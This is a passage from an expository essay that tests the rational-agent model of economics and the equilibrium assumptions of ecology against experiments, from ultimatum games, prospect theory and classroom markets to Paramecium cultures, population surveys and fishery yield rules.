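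Ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain the difference. Even among the Shona of Zimbabwe, the least extreme case, proposers would have had to value a 50 per cent chance of winning $9 at no more than four cents. But proposers did not know how often people reject offers, and the researchers accept that pessimism about rejection could explain the average offers. The dictator game gives clearer evidence, because the second player cannot refuse. The Hadza still gave away 20 per cent on average, the Orma of Kenya 31 per cent and the Tsimane of Bolivia 32 per cent.

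Larger sums do not make people selfish either. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income barely changes the results, and some Americans have refused offers of $80 out of $400. Offers also tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more and cooperated more outside the family, although one might expect the people who trade the most to behave most like economic man.

These results are compatible with consistent preferences, since a responder who prefers nothing to an unfair $2 may still rank all possible divisions without contradicting herself. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether people's choices were consistent by letting them share money and varying how much it cost them to give. Nearly all of them chose as if they were maximising a utility function, although many were generous.

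It is harder to say what that function looks like. A smooth dislike of inequality is a natural correction to economic man, but it seems to leave out the special status of an equal split. With that correction, an offer of 49 per cent would be almost as acceptable as one of 50. Teachers have since run the game more than 10,000 times on MobLab, an online platform for classroom experiments. In games that students played once, acceptance jumped by about 16 percentage points at exactly half. Responders took about seven seconds to decide on an equal split and almost 11 seconds on 49 per cent.

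### The Allais choices

For choices between uncertain outcomes, economists usually add a requirement to the definition of economic man. He multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. This is expected utility theory. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices that cause trouble for it. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

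| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people prefer D to C, because a 10 per cent chance of $5 million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But A and B differ only on the first 11 tickets, and on those tickets they are identical to C and D. Writing u for utility, a preference for A over B means that

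0.11u($1 million) > 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(0)

once the 89 shared tickets cancel out. A preference for D over C means the opposite. No utility function allows both.

Allais thought people who choose this way are reasonable and the theory is wrong. They have not ranked the options in a circle, so they still fit the definition of economic man that economists start with. They violate only the added requirement, called independence, that outcomes two options share should not affect the choice between them.

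The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a more serious problem in 1979. When they offered people a choice between an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 Israeli pounds and 3,000 for sure, 80 per cent took the sure 3,000. When they cut both chances by three quarters, to 20 and 25 per cent, 65 per cent chose the larger prize, which again violates independence. They then described the second choice as a two-stage game. Players had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage, where they would get either 3,000 for sure or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and they had to choose before the game began. The overall chances were still 25 and 20 per cent, but now 78 per cent chose the 3,000.

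Here people reversed their preference because the description changed, so no ranking of prizes and chances fits their choices. An economist could treat these choices as consistent by counting the description as part of the option, but then almost any pattern of choices would be consistent.

### How prospect theory explains the choices

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, replaces both parts of the calculation. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth. They also replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p). A chance p of gaining x is then worth

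w(p) × v(x)

The value function v flattens out as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. In their 1992 estimates, a gain of x has a value of x to the power 0.88, and a loss of the same size hurts 2.25 times as much. The weighting function exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones. For gains, the same estimates give these weights:

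| Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 |
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 1 |

If the value of 3,000 is one, the value of 4,000 is about 1.29. The 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 0.61 × 1.29, or 0.78, so the sure 3,000 is better. In the second choice, the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 0.34 and the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29, so the larger prize is better. With ordinary probabilities in place of the weights, the larger prize would be slightly better in both choices. The reversal therefore comes from the drop in weight between certainty and 80 per cent. To explain the two-stage game, Kahneman and Tversky added that people ignore the first stage because it is the same for both options.

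The theory also explains why one person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The blog Data Colada gives the example of paying more than $1 for a 1 per cent chance of winning $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $100. With the 1992 estimates, the chance of winning is worth about $3.70. Loss aversion explains why the same person would turn down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100.

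By the late 2010s, psychologists had failed to repeat many well-known findings, and one controversial paper argued that the evidence for loss aversion was weaker than it seemed. According to IPS News' *The Science Behind Human Irrationality Just Passed a Huge Test* (2020), this led Kai Ruggeri to assemble an international team to repeat Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts to suit the time and place. They obtained the original result for 94 per cent of the questions, and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used against expected utility, though some effects were smaller than in 1979. A third of the participants had heard of loss aversion, but Columbia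 Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion* reports that this had only a weak effect on their choices.

The study is strong evidence that people answer these questions the way Kahneman and Tversky found. But the questions were hypothetical, so it does not show that people choose the same way with their own money. It also does not show why people answer as they do.

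### Would people be rational if it mattered more?

Defenders of economic man often suspect that people make mistakes in experiments because so little depends on the answer. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where a research budget could afford very large rewards. One group got no reward for good answers, another got standard laboratory payments, and a third could win 100 times as much, which was more than a month's income according to the 2021 working paper by Enke and colleagues.

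The tasks covered four common errors. In one, people judge how likely something is without considering how common it is. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test would give ten true alarms and 99 false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance of being ill. Many people would guess about 90 per cent. The other errors were letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, failing to think through hypothetical cases, and giving the first answer that comes to mind.

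With the largest rewards, students took 40 per cent longer to answer, so they were evidently trying harder, but their answers improved very little or not at all. This is evidence against the idea that people calculate correctly whenever enough is at stake. However, the tasks had correct answers, whereas the choice between a gamble and a sure sum is partly a matter of taste, so the study does not show how large stakes would affect the Allais choices.

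Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, questions whether those choices have much to do with risk. He asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. For a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $25, the mirror pays 10 per cent of $25, or $2.50, for certain, so attitudes to risk should not affect its value. Yet people overvalued such mirrors much as they overvalued unlikely prizes, and those who made the largest errors with mirrors tended to show the strongest pattern with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make in working out what a complicated payment is worth.

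For anyone who uses prospect theory to judge what is good for people, it matters whether a person's choices reflect a dislike of losses or difficulty working out what a gamble is worth. An adviser should respect the dislike but help with the arithmetic.

Banki and colleagues (2025), in a comment on *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, reanalysed Oprea's data. They found that 75 per cent of his participants made errors on questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. These participants also chose a plainly worse option five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. The similar results for lotteries and mirrors came from this group. Mistaking the mirrors for lotteries would explain why they valued the two alike. Most of the other participants valued the mirrors at roughly the amount the mirrors paid.

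Oprea answered that his critics refute claims he does not make. He says his argument is that complexity influences how people value lotteries. In his reply to Data Colada he denies that he rejected prospect theory, which describes what people choose but not why. On this narrower reading the two sides are closer than the titles suggest. But the comprehension errors are a serious problem for the original experiment, and someone would have to repeat it with people who understand the mirrors to show how much of the pattern comes from complexity. Expected utility describes the choices badly on either explanation.

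### Markets in a classroom

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Vernon Smith (1962) tested the claim about markets with students who shouted out offers. Each buyer got a card with the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller got a card with the least she could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. The first test had 11 buyers, with limits from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers with the same limits. At $2, six buyers could buy and six sellers could sell, so $2 was the equilibrium price.

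The rules allowed other outcomes. If each buyer had traded with the seller whose card had the same number, there would have been 11 trades and nobody would have gained anything. At equilibrium there are six trades and the traders gain $7.50 in total, the most they can. In the experiment the average price was $1.80 in the first trading period, $1.86 in the second, and $2.02 or $2.03 in the last three.

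Prices moved strongly towards equilibrium in most of Smith's ten experiments. In one exception, every seller had the same limit of $3.10, so the predicted price left sellers with no profit, and after four periods the average price was still $3.32. Prices also seemed to approach equilibrium less reliably when only sellers could make offers. Smith drew cautious conclusions, limited to markets where everyone hears all the offers and traders cannot collude. His traders also could not resell what they bought. In laboratory markets where people can hold and resell assets, prices often move far from the value that theory predicts.

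A pilot experiment resembled the fishery more closely, since sellers decided before each period whether to enter the market, and those who entered had to cover their costs even if they sold nothing. The price moved erratically at first and approached its long-run equilibrium of $4.50 more slowly than in the other tests. This gives a small reason to doubt the fishery model's assumption that owners enter and leave immediately.

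Later classroom markets provide far more data. Teachers ran about 2,000 experiments on MobLab between 2013 and 2017, which included some 9,000 trading periods in markets like Smith's. Opening prices were on average 15 per cent above equilibrium, but closing prices were only about 2 per cent above it, with little difference between countries. Students achieved an average of 82 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Most were not trading for money, and few had more than two periods to learn. They made about a tenth fewer trades than the theory predicts. The equilibrium model therefore predicted final prices well and gains from trade somewhat less well.

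Students on the same platform typically offered about 40 per cent in the ultimatum game, so they were not selfish by nature. A buyer in a large market can hardly make the outcome fairer, because if she refuses a price she thinks unjust, someone else will accept it. In Musgrave's terms, selfishness may be a negligibility assumption when predicting the market price, though it clearly is not when predicting a bargain between two people.

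### Traders with zero intelligence

In the late 1980s, Shyam Sunder taught a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that his students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Dan Gode wrote a one-line program that asks a random price between its cost and $200 when selling, and bids a random amount between zero and the good's value to it when buying. It never makes a loss, but it has no memory, does not learn and does not try to maximise its profit.

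With 12 of these traders, prices ended up close to the equilibrium range of $82 to $86. The traders obtained around 99 per cent of the possible gains, about the same as Sunder's human students. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a programming error that would explain the result. They published it in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) and argued that the efficiency comes mostly from the rules of the auction.

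Suppose a good is worth $150 to one buyer and $50 to another, and each bids at random between $0 and that value. The first buyer bids more than $50 two-thirds of the time and then always wins. In the remaining third, each is equally likely to win. So the buyer who values the good more outbids the other five times out of six, without trying to. Similarly, sellers with low costs usually make the lowest offers. The market therefore tends to match the people who have the most to gain from trading.

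Gary Becker had used a similar idea in 1962 to show that demand falls when prices rise even if people choose at random. Someone with $100 who divides it randomly between fish and bread spends $50 on fish on average. If the price of fish doubles, that $50 buys half as much.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute both of Gode and Sunder's main claims. First, they deny that prices converge. In typical periods, the spread of prices was about five times as large with the random traders as with people. In the simulations, the spread narrows somewhat during each period and widens again when the next one starts. They ask whether anyone would say a wheat market had settled if its prices did this every day.

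Second, Gode and Sunder had described the no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A real market can stop buyers from spending money they do not have, but not from paying more than the good is worth to them, because nobody else knows that value. The rule therefore describes how the traders behave. When Gode and Sunder removed it, the market worked badly. *Is Individual Rationality Essential to Market Price Formation?* likewise finds that the traders do not maximise but accept only trades that make them better off.

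Both objections seem right, and "zero intelligence" is a misleading name. But refusing to make a loss is a much weaker requirement than always choosing the best option, and Sunder himself now describes the traders as having a weak form of rationality. The experiment still shows that a market can achieve nearly all the possible gains when none of its traders is anything like economic man.

### Testing the agent where the theories differ

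This result limits what economists can learn from successful predictions, which Friedman used to defend economic man. Suppose an economist thinks it equally likely that the traders in some market maximise their profits or merely avoid losses. The market has a 95 per cent chance of being highly efficient if they maximise, and a 90 per cent chance if they merely avoid losses. If the market turns out to be highly efficient, the probability that the traders maximise rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. The correct prediction hardly confirms economic man, because a quite different kind of agent was almost as likely to produce the same result.

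To learn about the traders, one has to look at something on which the theories disagree, such as the correlation between consecutive price changes. If every price is an independent random draw, an unusually high price will probably be followed by a lower one. Consecutive changes share the middle price, which enters the first change with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. If the variance of prices is σ², the covariance of the two changes is −σ² and the variance of each is 2σ², so their correlation is −½. A theory in which traders anticipate one another's strategies predicts a correlation of zero, and one in which they only respond to the market predicts a positive correlation. In the MobLab markets, the correlation was −0.46, close to the −½ predicted for random traders.

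Other details suggest that the traders were thinking. Buyers with the most to gain tended to trade early, and this tendency was stronger than random bidding would produce. Price variation also fell from one period to the next, which cannot happen if traders have no memory. In the smallest markets, behaviour was closer to what the strategic theories predict. The students were therefore neither perfect calculators nor random bidders, although the closing prices alone could not have shown this.

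Economists also cannot assume that a good market will always make up for its traders' limits, since people may avoid markets they find too complicated. Magnani and Wang report an experiment on complete markets, which are ideal in standard theory because people can trade claims on every possible outcome and so insure against anything. They estimate that their complete market was several times as complex for participants as an incomplete one, and they found that cognitive limits can affect which kind of market people prefer.

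### What defenders can still say

Many economists reply that they meant economic man as a benchmark, not a description of people. The experiments show why a benchmark is useful. Henrich and colleagues needed to know what a money-maximising proposer would offer before they could say that real proposers offered more. Smith needed a theory of where prices should end up before he could say that they converged there. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), an earlier report on the same research as Henrich and colleagues' study, also concludes that economists need not abandon the rational-actor framework. They can still assume that people pursue their goals without assuming that money is the only one.

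This is a fair defence of using the model, but if economic man is only a benchmark, the model's successful predictions are not evidence that people resemble him. An economist who uses the model to forecast how people will respond to a tax is making a claim about people, so the experiments are relevant evidence.

Sunder defends the theory of markets instead of the rational agent. Critics object that competitive equilibrium requires people to optimise, which psychologists have shown they often don't do. If markets can get close to equilibrium without optimisers, that criticism fails. His argument is persuasive for auctions like Smith's, where traders know what a good is worth to them and can see every offer. It applies much less to markets for houses or pensions, where people rarely trade and may not know what they are buying. It also does not solve the problem Scarf found, because the auctions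 had only one good, and Scarf's prices failed to settle in a market with three.

Defenders can also point out that some behavioural findings fail to replicate. In 2016 a team of economists repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading journals and confirmed 11 of them, usually with smaller effects. Critics of economic man should therefore not treat every reported bias as established. But this reply is weakest against the findings most relevant here. Researchers have repeated the ultimatum game all over the world, and the results from prospect theory's original questions held up in a test across 19 countries. Nor can defenders dismiss these findings as artificial, because the market results they like best come from the same kind of experiment, often with the same kind of student.

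## Testing whether real populations are at equilibrium

Vernon Smith knew where prices in his classroom markets should settle because he had written each trader's price limit on a card. An ecologist usually has to estimate a population's equilibrium from the same counts used to test whether the population has reached it. Laboratory cultures come closest to Smith's situation, because the experimenter can fix the food supply and temperature, keep other species out, and start again if something goes wrong.

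### Microbes in glass tubes

*The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes how Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled animals that eat bacteria. Every day he renewed their food and removed a tenth of each culture to count the animals in it. Each species, when grown alone, multiplied and then levelled off, much as the logistic equation implies. In one set of tubes, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64.

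When he put them together, they were using all the food by the fifth day, with about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. A unit of *P. caudatum* needs 1.64 times as much food (105 ÷ 64), so the mixture ate the same amount as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would have. The total had reached its limit, but the proportions kept changing until *P. caudatum* disappeared.

Gause traced this to the daily sampling. Both species lost a tenth of their volume, but *P. aurelia* grew back faster and took some of the food that had supported *P. caudatum*. With his growth rates, one round of loss and recovery raises *P. aurelia* from 64 to about 65 units and lowers *P. caudatum* from 25 to about 24.5. His equations predicted which species would win, but he did not trust them to predict how fast. The winner also depended on the bacteria, whose waste harmed *P. caudatum*. Without that kind of bacteria,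 *P. caudatum* grew faster, but *P. aurelia* still coped better with the animals' own waste, so either could win.

Gause then tested the prediction that predators and prey should cycle. He put five *P. caudatum* in a tube of oat broth and two days later added three *Didinium*, predators that each need a fresh *Paramecium* about every three hours. The predators multiplied, ate all the prey and starved. He repeated the experiment many times, sometimes with hundreds of thousands of animals, and always got this result. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, predators become scarce before they can eat all their prey. But starving *Didinium* keep dividing into smaller animals that can still hunt, and three of them without food became about seven in a day.

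When sediment at the bottom of the tube gave the prey a place to hide, the results varied from tube to tube. After two days, the predators had eaten all the prey in four of 30 tubes, and the other 26 still held between two and 38 prey. In another experiment, the predators had died out in eight of 25 tubes after six days, leaving only prey. With these two species, Gause got repeated cycles only by adding new animals of both kinds at regular intervals. He later reported fluctuations of the Lotka–Volterra type in a different pair, *Paramecium bursaria* and yeast.

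### Fifty cycles

In later experiments, laboratory cycles often stopped after a while because a species died out or the numbers settled. Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system*, kept cycles going much longer with rotifers, tiny freshwater animals, and the algae they eat. They used chemostats, vessels in which fresh nutrients flow in and old culture flows out at a constant rate. One culture lasted more than a year and went through over 50 cycles, about 300 rotifer generations.

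A cycle took 6.7 days on average. Most of the time, rotifer numbers lagged algae numbers by about a quarter of a cycle, as theory predicts. In five cultures with the same two species, this pattern held 66 per cent of the time, typically for 58 days in a row. Between these stretches, both species kept fluctuating but lost their regular timing, typically for 23 days, and then recovered it on their own. Random data can also produce regular stretches, but these typically lasted only 15 days.

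The recovery counts against the original Lotka–Volterra model, in which each disturbance permanently shifts the populations to a different cycle. Blasius and colleagues conclude that their cultures had a stable cycle, one that the populations return to after a disturbance. When they increased the flow of liquid through the cultures, the cycles died out, as their own model had predicted. The experiments therefore confirm that predation can sustain a cycle, but they were done in a vessel without weather, disease or other species.

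### The paradox of the plankton

Gause's *Paramecium* experiments are the standard illustration of the competitive exclusion principle, which states that a community at equilibrium cannot contain more species than there are resources, or separate niches. Suppose that two species of algae both live on phosphorus. Species A needs two micrograms per litre for its births to balance its deaths, and species B needs three, so no single concentration can hold both populations steady. If A keeps the concentration at two, B's deaths exceed its births and it dies out. With several resources, each species still needs resource levels at which its births balance its deaths, and when there are more species than resources, generally no set of levels works for all of them.

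Yet dozens of species of algae can share the same water, although they all seem to live on light and a few nutrients. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton. According to Arnoulx de Pirey, the commonly accepted explanation is that plankton never reach the equilibrium at which only a few species would survive.

Changing conditions are one possible reason. Suppose A outgrows B by two per cent a day in warm water, and B outgrows A by the same amount in cold water. After 60 warm days, A has gained on B by a factor of about 3.3, and 60 cold days undo this. But if the warm season is always a little longer, A still excludes B eventually, so alternating seasons alone may only delay exclusion. Populations can also fluctuate without seasons. Arnoulx de Pirey cites plankton whose numbers fluctuated for several years under constant conditions, and bacterial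 communities that settled in some experiments and kept fluctuating in others.

The paradox doesn't prove that plankton are out of equilibrium, because ecologists may have missed some of the resources that the species divide among themselves. Gause explained that several species of tern could live side by side in a steady community because they divided resources in this way. But if ecologists can propose another resource after counting the species, they can reconcile equilibrium with any number of species. To test for equilibrium this way, they need to list the resources before they count the species.

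### Surveys that disagree

Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists mostly of yearly or monthly counts. Sibly, Barker and colleagues, in *On the stability of populations of mammals, birds, fish and insects* (2007), studied 634 populations and concluded that most would remain stable despite fluctuations from year to year. They estimated each population's return rate, which measures how strongly it moves back towards equilibrium. In the yearly version of the logistic equation, the return rate is r, and when r = 1 a population near equilibrium returns to it in a single year. The average return rate was about one. It was slightly higher in insects, and in mammals it fell as body size increased. Only one population appeared chaotic.

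The counts came from the Global Population Dynamics Database, as Imperial College London's *Updating the Global Population Dynamics Database* explains. In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022) used the same database and found chaos in about a third of populations. They kept only 172 series, each with at least 30 counts and no major gaps, and used methods that assume less about how populations grow.

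| Survey | What the model uses to predict the next count | Populations | Classed as chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibly and colleagues | The current count, in a fixed formula | 634 | 1 |
| Rogers and colleagues | The current count, in a fixed formula | 172 | 6% or less |
| Rogers and colleagues | The current count, with no fixed formula | 172 | 10% |
| Rogers and colleagues | As many past counts as improve the prediction, with no fixed formula | 172 | 34% |

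The predator-prey example shows why past counts matter. A population of 200 prey grows by 20 a year when there are 40 predators and shrinks by 20 a year when there are 60. A model that uses only the current number of prey makes the same prediction in both cases, so the difference appears as noise. Previous counts show whether prey numbers have been rising or falling, and so whether predators are scarce or common.

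More flexible methods might also mistake noise for chaos, so Rogers and colleagues tested them on simulated populations. The method behind the 34 per cent figure missed 29 per cent of the chaotic populations and wrongly classed four per cent of the others as chaotic. If the error rates were the same for real populations, about 45 per cent of them would be chaotic. Longer series were also classed as chaotic more often, including 58 per cent of those with at least 70 counts.

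The overall figure of 34 per cent depends on which species and places were sampled, so it cannot be taken as the share of all animal populations that are chaotic. About 80 per cent of the plankton series were chaotic, but only 18 per cent of the bird series and 16 per cent of the mammal series. Nearly all the plankton series came from one place, where the species may share the same fluctuations. When Rogers and colleagues counted places instead of series, 12 out of 57 were chaotic, or 21 per cent, which is still far more than one in 634. Most of the disagreement seems to come from whether the model uses past counts or only the current one.

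Ecologists also disagree about how strongly populations are regulated, meaning how strongly they tend to grow when small and shrink when large. Sibly, Barker and colleagues, in *On the regulation of populations of mammals, birds, fish, and insects* (2005), estimated how growth depends on population size in 1,780 time series. As numbers rose, growth per head fell steeply at first and then flattened out, instead of falling in a straight line as it does in the logistic equation. This would make the pull towards equilibrium weak in populations that are already large. Grainger and colleagues list two later surveys that found weak regulation, from 2010 and 2012, and one from 2020 that found strong regulation.

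Counting errors can make an unregulated population look regulated. Suppose a population drifts up and down with no tendency to return to any particular size, and observers sometimes count ten per cent too many. After such a mistake, the next count will usually be lower, as if crowding had slowed the population's growth.

These surveys don't show how often populations are at equilibrium. A chaotic population can be at equilibrium in the loose sense if its mean and variance stay constant, and a well-regulated population may be far from equilibrium because of a recent fire. Grainger and colleagues looked for a study designed to measure how often populations are at equilibrium across many kinds of animals, but found none.

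### A test on flour beetles

They also checked how ecologists deal with equilibrium when they test theories that assume it. They chose five such theories, including one about how competitors coexist and one about how metabolism limits populations, and took the ten most cited tests of each. Of these 50 papers, 48 per cent stated that the theory assumed equilibrium. In 18 per cent, the researchers had observed that their system, or a stand-in for it, was at equilibrium, and in six per cent they assumed that it was. Another 12 per cent used a departure from equilibrium as part of the experiment, or to explain why the theory fitted badly. In 22 per cent, the method made a separate check unnecessary.

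To make checking easier, Grainger and colleagues suggest a procedure and demonstrate it on three populations of flour beetles, which they counted every two weeks for 11 weeks. The first step is to fit a growth model. Writing n for the logarithm of the number of beetles, they used

next n = r + b × current n

If b is between zero and one, a population away from its equilibrium closes part of the gap between one count and the next. At equilibrium the next n equals the current n, so

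n = r/(1 − b)

Suppose r is 1.3 and b is 0.74. Then n is 5 at equilibrium, which is about 148 beetles. A population of 74 would grow to about 89 by the next count and to about 127 after five counts.

The second step is to find out how uncertain the estimates are. For the real beetles, b was 0.74, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.62 to 0.86. The whole interval is below one, so the fitted populations have an equilibrium that they return to. The last step is to calculate a 95 per cent interval for the equilibrium number and check whether the latest count lies inside it. It did in all three populations, and Grainger and colleagues concluded there was no evidence that any of them was out of equilibrium.

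This wording is careful, but they also write that they used the method to "confirm" that the beetles had reached equilibrium, which is a stronger claim. Fewer counts give a wider interval, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose five counts give an estimated equilibrium of 150 beetles, with an interval from 60 to 375. A population of 70 would pass, although it is less than half the estimate. With ten times as many counts, the interval might run from 112 to 200, and the same population would fail.

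The method is Bayesian, so its results depend on both the data and a prior, a statement of which values seemed plausible beforehand. The prior for b was centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the chance that b was one or more was below one per cent before the data were considered. This may be reasonable for flour beetles, which biologists know well. For a poorly known species with six counts, much of the evidence for an equilibrium would come from the prior.

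Ecologists can better support a claim of equilibrium by deciding in advance how large a gap would be harmless, say ten per cent, and then showing that the gap is almost certainly smaller. They can also use two tests from economics that Grainger and colleagues mention. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test starts by assuming that a series wanders without returning to a constant mean, while the KPSS test starts by assuming that it is stationary. If the first assumption is rejected and the second is not, the case for equilibrium is much stronger than either test could make alone.

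### When a departure does no harm

Whether a departure from equilibrium matters depends on how a theory uses equilibrium, and Grainger and colleagues distinguish three uses. One is to measure a property of a species under standard conditions. An ecologist comparing carrying capacities at two temperatures has to wait until both populations have stopped growing, or the slower-growing one will seem to have the lower capacity. The new fishery's catches with 20 boats gave the wrong maximum sustainable yield for the same reason. But a theory may need only a constant mean and variance. In a test of whether a newcomer can invade an established population, for example, the established population may fluctuate as long as it has no trend.

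Equilibrium can also explain a broad pattern, such as the rule that larger animals live at lower densities. If densities range from one animal per square kilometre to 10,000, having some populations at half their equilibrium size barely affects the pattern. Researchers have found that communities on rocky shores still follow this rule after people have disturbed them. A departure from equilibrium may even be informative, for instance when a species is missing from places that suit it because it is still spreading. Departures are a bigger problem when researchers use the pattern to infer the process behind it, because a recent disturbance can distort the numbers.

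Assuming equilibrium is most dangerous in forecasting. A system may seem steady for a long time and then change suddenly, so an ecologist who measured it only before the change would mistake a passing phase for an equilibrium. Where disturbances are frequent, Grainger and colleagues recommend using models that don't assume equilibrium, or asking a different question, such as how long a population will take to die out.

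### Classifying whole communities

Testing a community is harder, because 50 species can affect one another in 2,450 ways and no survey is long enough to measure each effect. In *Consistent determination of stability regimes in natural ecological communities*, Megías, Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) instead estimate only the average effect and how much the effects vary. They model a "representative" species, which stands for all the others, by fitting Lotka–Volterra equations that include random disturbances.

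In their model, the key quantity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a species' numbers divided by their mean. Species tend to stay away from zero and can coexist when it is below one, but they spend much of their time close to extinction when it is above one. The table gives the values implied by the estimates for eight real communities, and the chance that the representative species is very scarce at any given time.

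| Community | Coefficient of variation | Chance of being very scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Trees on Barro Colorado Island | 0.7–1.0 | Under 1% |
| Gut bacteria in women | About 0.9 | 4–5% |
| Groundfish | 1.0–1.1 | 2–3% |
| North American breeding birds | 1.1–1.3 | 3–5% |
| Rodents | 1.7–1.9 | 32% |
| Algae in Lake Müggelsee | 2.8–3.0 | 47–49% |
| Animal plankton in Lake Müggelsee | 2.9–3.0 | 51–52% |
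| Animal plankton in Lake Zürich | 2.9–3.2 | 54–55% |

The boundary between the two conditions is blurred when the number of species is limited, and Megías and colleagues place the first four communities mostly within this blurred region. The other four are clearly in the unstable group. Earlier studies had given reasons to expect stability or instability in six of the eight communities, and the new results broadly match those expectations in five. The gut bacteria were more stable than expected.

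The low stability values for plankton are hard to interpret because the model treats disturbances as random from one moment to the next, while real plankton follow the seasons. An alga with 1,000 cells per millilitre for two months of every year and ten cells per millilitre for the other ten months would have a coefficient of variation of 2.1, which would put it in the unstable group even if every year were the same. The method also treats counting errors as environmental disturbance, which makes communities look less stable. Because it assumes that the statistical properties of the community stay constant, it can distinguish a calm equilibrium from a turbulent one but cannot show that an equilibrium exists.

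*Time-varying ecological interactions characterise equilibrium and stability* (2025) comes closer to that question by testing whether the effects of species on one another change in a steady way. It covers wild bees, annual plants, lizards and two groups of seabirds, over periods of eight to 43 years. The researchers let each effect depend on rainfall or temperature, recorded whether it was positive or negative at each time, and compared how often the signs changed in different periods. For equilibrium, they also required each kind of change to be as common as its reverse. They report that the changes settle into this balance.

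This is weaker evidence than it sounds. For the bees and the plants, the fitted effects change only when rainfall does, so a steady pattern of changes may mostly reflect a steady pattern of rainfall. The lizards and seabirds were sampled only once a year, so the researchers had to use a simpler model in which the effects cannot change sign. The five bee species form only ten pairs, while there are 16 possible kinds of change to compare. A community could also pass this test while its species were declining.

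### How long and how wide to look

A claim that a population is at equilibrium must specify a period and an area. In the worked case, the prey population has no net change over a full cycle, but someone who counted it only during its decline of about ten years would see it fall by half.

Grainger and colleagues suggest finding the right period by averaging the rate of change over windows of different lengths and looking for the length at which the average is zero. For a regular cycle, this is the length of one cycle. Any two equal counts give a window with no net change, even if one good year has briefly interrupted a long decline, so researchers should also check that the average stays near zero wherever the window starts. A longer record can also overturn an earlier finding of balance, as it did for the moose on Isle Royale.

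The size of the area studied matters in the same way. Grainger and colleagues use the example of yeast that lives in flower nectar. In a single flower the yeast multiplies, stops growing for a while and dies when the flower wilts, so it never reaches a lasting equilibrium. Suppose a meadow always has 1,000 flowers, 600 of them with yeast. Each day a fifth of the flowers with yeast wilt, clean ones open in their place, and pollinators carry yeast to 30 per cent of the 400 flowers that had none. The meadow loses 120 flowers with yeast and gains 120, so the number with yeast stays at 600.

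A population isn't always closer to equilibrium when measured over a larger area. A species that is moving north as the climate warms may keep steady numbers for 20 years in a valley in the middle of its range, while it dies out at the southern edge and spreads at the northern one. An ecologist could use an equilibrium model to estimate the valley's carrying capacity, but the same model would be wrong for the species as a whole, and eventually for the valley too.

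## Setting policy by the model

An ecologist who overestimates a valley's carrying capacity can correct the figure in the next paper, but the mistake is more serious once a government has used the figure to decide how many animals people may catch or keep. Donhauser (2016) writes in *Theoretical ecology as etiological from the start* that the world's leading environmental agencies look to ecological theory as an objective guide for such decisions. Economists have long advised governments on taxes and fines. In the four cases below, a result from one or both models became a rule.

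### The largest catch that lasts

In the fishery model with a growth rate of 0.4 and a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes, the maximum sustainable yield is 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 500 tonnes. Officials inferred that a real stock also has a maximum sustainable yield, that scientists can estimate it, and that the fleet should catch that amount. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires coastal states to keep fished populations at levels that can produce this yield. Tsikliras and Froese (2019) report that the vast majority of regional fishery bodies have adopted the concept.

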